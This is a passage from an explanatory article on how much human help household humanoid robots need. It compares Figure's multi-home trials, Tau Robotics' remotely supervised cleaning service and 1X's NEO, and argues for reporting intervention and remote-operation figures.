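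The test also shows why any measure of how much help a robot needs should be reported with the range of homes it worked in. Figure's previous system, Helix 02, ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours, far longer than any chore in the 30 homes, so a buyer who compared only hours without help would pick it over Helix 2.5. But Helix 02 had learned from data that Figure collected in the places where it would work. In Figure's comparison, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate with half as much training data for the chore, and it did so in homes it had never seen.

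Some of the successes included mistakes that the robot fixed by itself. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* (腾讯科技) reports that after a bad grasp or fold, the robot could step back and reposition itself, or walk round to the other side of the bed. These recoveries rightly don't count as interventions, since nobody helped. People did set out the toys, towels and bedding before each trial, so the score covers the robot's work from a prepared start. On the ladder of responsibility, Figure tested whether the robots could complete tasks. The robots didn't have to notice that a bed needed making or decide which room to do first.

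### A cleaning service with people behind it

Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots that still need a good deal of help into customers' homes. The service started in San Francisco in late July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. The robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty the rubbish and clear light clutter. An adult has to stay at home for the whole visit.

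Accounts differ on how much of this work people do. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, says in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* that a human operator and AI jointly control each robot. In humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*, he says that a person operates the robot from a central location and AI assists. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians who supervise the AI through VR goggles and can step in when a robot gets stuck.

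On Beer and colleagues' scale, these descriptions would put the robots at different levels, since the person does most of the work in the second account and the AI does most of it in the third. All the descriptions may be accurate if the division of labour varies by chore. Figures for how much of each chore a remote operator does would settle this, but published reports on the service lack them. humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that the television report it draws on gave no autonomy metrics.

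Koch told CBS News that the robot doesn't know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum. For now, people mostly decide where it vacuums. Baker and colleagues say a robot vacuum's autonomy lies in making that decision, so by their standard Tau's $50,000 humanoid is less autonomous in this respect than an ordinary robot vacuum that plans its own route.

Tau expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. Until then, the most useful figure to track is the number of robots each technician supervises. If every robot has its own technician, an hour of cleaning still takes at least an hour of a person's time, spent in an office instead of the customer's kitchen. The arrangement may still suit everyone, because technicians can clean homes without travelling to them and the robots' camera recordings help train the AI that is supposed to take over.

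Permits may eventually give outsiders better data. KQED reports on a county resolution intended to create permits for humanoid robots, partly so that officials can track their rollout and assess risks such as fires and job losses. A permit could also require companies to report interventions and remote hours. This would especially help in estimating job losses, because a robot with a full-time operator replaces less labour than one that works alone.

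### What NEO's buyers can know in advance

1X sells its NEO humanoid directly to households. 1X (2026) announced in April that it had begun full-scale production at its California factory. It said the first robots were going to its research lab and internal home tests, and that it planned to start shipping to customers later in the year. It had sold its first year's production capacity, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of NEO's launch in October 2025.

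Those buyers had little evidence of what NEO could do alone. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* recounts that when the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot at 1X's headquarters that month, a person in a VR headset controlled everything it did, so the remote share was 100%. Robot models have improved a great deal since then, so that demonstration is weak evidence of how the robot customers receive will perform. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first.

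1X says NEO arrives with "basic autonomy", a term that fits almost any robot. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that the company had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. 1X presents the sessions in which its experts guide NEO as a way for the robot to learn while it completes the task.

If that works, the remote share should fall from month to month in each home. 1X could show this, because its own systems connect the experts and could log every minute. The company would have to report the share for a fixed list of chores, because total remote hours would fall when owners stopped booking an expert for the laundry, whether the robot had learned to fold shirts or the owners had gone back to folding them themselves.
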